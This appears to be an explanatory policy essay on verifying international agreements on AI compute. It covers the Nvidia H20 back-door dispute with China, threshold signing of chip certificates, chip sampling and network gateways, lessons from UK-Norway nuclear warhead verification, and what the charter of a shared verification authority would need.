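On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips, but published no evidence of a back door. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and its security chief wrote that back doors and kill switches "would be a gift to hackers", according to Freedom Bunker.

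Outsiders can't fully check that denial, because the firmware on Nvidia's GPUs is closed-source. Even if no back door exists today, a Chinese ministry choosing chips for its data centres may worry that one could be added later. Nvidia can sign new firmware and has to obey American law, and some members of Congress have openly asked for chips that won't start without a licence.

Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 officials urged them to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. The Financial Times reported that in September the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding had to use Chinese AI chips. After Trump said in December that he would allow H200 exports, TRT World reported that analysts doubted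 Beijing would let companies buy the chip.

Security was probably not the only motive. China wants its own chip industry to grow, and suspicion of Nvidia helps Huawei. The $2.4 billion in sales shows that many Chinese buyers still wanted American chips in the autumn of 2026, regardless of their regulator's view. In July 2026 Beijing denounced the three US chip bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

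Nvidia now has to reassure both governments. It tells foreign customers that nobody can control their chips remotely, and it tells senators that its software helps to detect smuggling. Both statements can be true, because software can report on a chip without being able to stop it. In 2025 Nvidia could also say that customers installed the software voluntarily, but since 30 November 2026 neoclouds outside the United States have had to install it.

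## Could rivals rely on the same authority?

Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit large training runs, and each wanted proof that the other was complying. China would have little reason to accept Nvidia's certificates as that proof. If Washington ordered it to, Nvidia could use its root key to certify a key that exists only on an ordinary computer, then use that second key to sign false reports about what American chips were doing. Nvidia could also hide a function in the chips it sells to China. American officials would have the same two worries about Huawei.

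### Splitting the key

Threshold signing splits the private key among several holders and requires a minimum number of them to sign each certificate, so no single party can forge one.

A secret can be shared this way using a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. One holder gets the point where x is 1 and y is 10, another gets (2, 13) and a third gets (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and follow it back to x = 0, where y is 7. One point isn't enough, because infinitely many lines pass through it. Real schemes use remainders after division by a large prime, and curves that take three or more points to determine. Each holder computes a piece of the signature from its own share, so nobody has to assemble the whole key.

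A chip can get a similar result by storing several public keys and requiring enough separate signatures. In Petrie and Aarne's flexHEG design, different groups could approve different kinds of updates.

Suppose there are five holders, any three can sign, and there is an independent 5 per cent chance that an attacker controls any given holder. The attacker can forge a signature by controlling three, four or five of them:

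- exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² ≈ 0.113%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 ≈ 0.003%
- all five: 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00003%

The total is about 0.12 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single holder. However, any three holders can block every signature by refusing to take part. The table assumes each holder also has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing.

| Rule | Chance of forgery | Refusals needed to block | Chance of a block |
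|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| Any one of five | 22.6% | 5 | 0.00003% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 3 | 0.12% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 1 | 22.6% |

Unanimity makes forgery almost impossible, but a single refusal then stops everything.

The forgery figures depend heavily on the five holders being independent of one another, which is doubtful. If all five bought the same signing device, one flaw could expose them all. Adding a 1 per cent chance of such a shared failure raises the chance of forgery from 0.12 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. Allied governments are not independent either. If three of the five holders were the United States, Britain and Japan, China would presumably treat them as one holder.

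Two American allies, two Chinese allies and one neutral country would be a fairer group. But either bloc could sign with the neutral country's help, so both would have to trust that country. If they didn't, each would insist that at least one of its own members take part in every signature. Each bloc would then have a veto, regardless of the number of holders.

How much a veto matters depends on what the holders sign. If they only certify new chips, a deadlock delays those chips but leaves old ones running, whereas a deadlock over operating licences eventually stops data centres. To avoid this, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that a country approve licences for its own chips on a few known machines while the other side monitors everything those machines send, which lets the other side see every licence but not refuse any.

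### Opening the design

Five honest holders could still certify a chip with a back door that none of them knew about. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) recommends that chip designers use open-source roots of trust, so that distrustful states can look for back doors themselves. The paper leaves supply-chain attacks unsolved. A factory could make something other than the published design, or include the published part as a decoy that controls nothing.

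Experts can also miss a deliberate weakness in a design they have read. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They think rivals might have to design the sensitive parts together from scratch, with each side justifying every choice. Joint design matters most for the tamper-proof enclosure, because mathematical proofs of correctness work less well for physical defences than for software.

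Rivals who can't cooperate even that far could each build their own security processor to the same specification. Every output would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if they disagreed. A back door in one would then achieve little without a matching one in the other, and other countries could trust the pair if they believed the two blocs weren't colluding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that security's share of the chip's cost might rise from 5 to 10 per cent. The two processors would still need an enclosure that both sides trusted, perhaps one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. This design would presumably also give each bloc a veto, because either could disable the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer.

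### Taking chips apart

Inspectors can check whether a factory followed the agreed design by picking finished chips at random, stripping them layer by layer and photographing each layer with an electron microscope. They then compare the pictures with the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest sampling about one device in 1,000 for extensive tests, with the most expensive imaging on only some of those. If the factory had altered 1,000 chips, the chance of sampling at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. With 100 altered chips, it would be under 10 per cent.

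Sampling is a reasonable defence against secretly training a large model, which would take many altered chips. It is a poor defence against model theft, since Aarne and Petrie say that one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model. Sampling one chip in 100 would raise the chance of finding at least one of 100 altered chips to 63 per cent. But if inspectors destroyed the chips they sampled, at $30,000 each, this would cost $300 million per million chips made.

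Sampling also works only if inspectors can tell a tampered chip from an unaltered one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. An adversary could, for example, alter the chemical doping of a few transistors or swap one piece of silicon inside the package. Nobody can patch such a flaw after the chip leaves the factory.

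### Watching from outside

Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a trusted chip by putting a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway hashes the traffic and sends the inspector only the digests. A passive optical splitter gives the data centre's operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that no secrets leave with the digests. The inspector later challenges some of the digests, and the operator must supply the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator misreported 0.1 per cent of its records, 3,200 random challenges would expose this 96 per cent of the time.

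The gateway also needs random numbers that neither side controls, which it gets from a coin-flip protocol. In the usual version, each side chooses a large random number and sends the other a digest of it. Both then reveal their numbers and add them. Neither side can change its number after sending the digest, so neither can control the total. Rivals could choose which chips to inspect this way, as long as the rules treated a refusal to reveal a number as a failed inspection.

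A gateway makes it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the building, but it doesn't stop the run. Someone also has to check for extra cables and hidden radios, and the gateway can't detect an undeclared data centre. Cankaya and colleagues have published only a design, and they expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months.

Separate verifiers for each side, or a public log of chip certificates, would help less. Separate verifiers guard against a biased verifier, and a log guards against certificates for chips that don't exist, but neither would expose a false report signed by a genuine chip.

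### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper, compares certificates from chips with methods that require less trust in the hardware. It covers rules on work that uses thousands of chips for several months, and draws on published research and 18 expert interviews. It had not been formally peer reviewed. It describes how ready these approaches are only in qualitative terms and gives no dates.

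| Layer | What it relies on | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Certificates that chips sign about their own work | Untrusted suppliers, and flaws that may be permanent | Limited versions exist; needs substantial research |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Needs substantial research |
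| Sensors outside the chips | Power use and other physical signs | Imprecise, with unsolved problems of analysis | Needs substantial research |
| Whistleblowers | Staff who report violations | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what staff say | Staff may lie well | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Spying by each state | Other countries can't easily check the findings | Already in use for other treaties |

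Chips could produce the most exact records of their own work, but according to the paper, the security of current and next-generation chips is unlikely to be robust. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate taps and sensors largely avoid both problems, because engineers can design them for security alone and add some versions to existing data centres. However, the paper predicts that a determined state could get around both methods until research makes substantial progress.

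Methods that rely on people, such as whistleblowing and interviews, need the least preparation, so an authority could begin with them while engineers worked on the hardware. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors and Google's paper on Gemini names 1,254, so a secret project of similar size would have many potential informants. But a government could use a smaller, carefully watched team, and AI may reduce the number of people it needs. Nobody has measured how well these methods work for AI.

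*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives a timeline for secure metering on chips. It uses CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years for widespread deployment. If work started in December 2026, deployment would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The paper also finds that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature.

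### What nuclear inspectors have tried

Researchers in nuclear arms control have worked on a very similar problem. An inspector wants to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, but the host can't reveal the warhead's design. A detector could measure the radiation and show only "pass" or "fail". But the host could rig the answer if it built the detector, and the inspector could build one that secretly records the measurements.

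In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began to design such a detector together. According to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010), they first field-tested two prototypes in June 2009, at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. The countries swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear state and Britain the inspector.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the team tested the detector on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, with European inspectors present. They then improved its accuracy and tested it on standard samples in 2014. In a laboratory, the detector could show whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold without revealing the exact ratio. The team built it from ordinary commercial parts and wrote the software in both a high-level and a low-level language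 to learn which version would be easier for both sides to check.

An inspection exercise in December 2010 went less well. Norway played the inspector at a British nuclear weapons site, and British security rules kept the Norwegians from seeing the building plans or learning how the containers were made. Both countries had helped build the detector, but without this information the Norwegians couldn't work out how the host might divert material or fool it, so they never developed a suitable inspection plan.

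In 2015 the two governments still called the detector a research tool and said several factors would make it hard to use in practice. They concluded that joint design can help both sides gain confidence. They distinguished this confidence from trust, since a state may trust a rival very little and still be confident of catching it if it cheats.

These results are only modestly encouraging for chips. Britain and Norway are allies, and their detector checked only one property of one metal. Inspectors would have to check many more properties of an AI chip, which has tens of billions of transistors and runs firmware that changes. But they can take a sample chip apart, which no host would allow with a warhead.

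Rivals have managed some joint monitoring. From 1993 to 2013, the United States bought fuel made from the uranium in Russian weapons, under an agreement that let it monitor the uranium's dilution. More than 25 countries have since worked on how to verify warhead dismantlement, and NTI's *IPNDV Phase II Summary Report* describes multilateral verification as possible but challenging.

### What would its charter have to say?

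Engineers have mostly left the study of the institution to others. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an AI agreement into rules, technical mechanisms and an institution to enforce the rules, but it assesses only whether the mechanisms are feasible.

The usual model for a shared authority is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which refers apparent violations to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. A neutral body like this would have less reason to steal a country's secrets than a rival's inspectors would. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that such a body would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence services. The paper suggests a compromise in which a national verification office hires citizens of other countries to conduct interviews.

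The charter would have to specify who gets a share of the signing key. If only countries that make chips had one, Malaysia would again have to obey an authority in which it had no say. If every country had one, a great power might persuade enough small members to sign for it. A workable rule might require approval from both major blocs and from some countries that host data centres. The charter would also have to specify who can change this rule, since a majority able to rewrite it could remove the other side's protection.

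Owners would need a way to appeal, especially if the authority could shut down chips. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require chips to be off whenever its technical body decided that existing checks couldn't rule out forbidden work. An honest owner could therefore lose the use of a data centre because the body's methods weren't good enough. A fair appeal would go to people who had no part in the decision, let the owner ask for a test by another laboratory, and have a deadline. The charter would also have to say whether the chips may run during the appeal. Allowing this would help an owner who is cheating but avoid punishing one who may be innocent.

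Someone would also have to pay for the authority's mistakes. If it wrongly stopped 1,000 chips that rent for $2 an hour each, a week's delay would cost the owner $336,000. International organisations usually have immunity from national courts, so the charter would need to provide its own compensation fund or arbitrators. Compensation wouldn't help much if the authority certified a country that was secretly training a forbidden model, because money wouldn't restore the security of that country's rival.

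Members would also need a way to remove the authority, as browser makers could with a careless one. For chips, this requires a trust anchor that somebody other than Nvidia can replace. The charter could let any four of the five holders in the earlier example install a new anchor. Any four would include at least one member of each bloc, so neither bloc could take over the authority alone. But any two holders could keep a bad authority in place by refusing to replace the anchor.

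It would help if the authority's mandate expired after, say, five years unless the members renewed it. Expiry is fairly safe if the authority only identifies chips and judges their state, since countries could go back to their own inspectors. But if chips needed the authority's licences to run, either bloc could shut down the other's data centres by refusing to renew the mandate.
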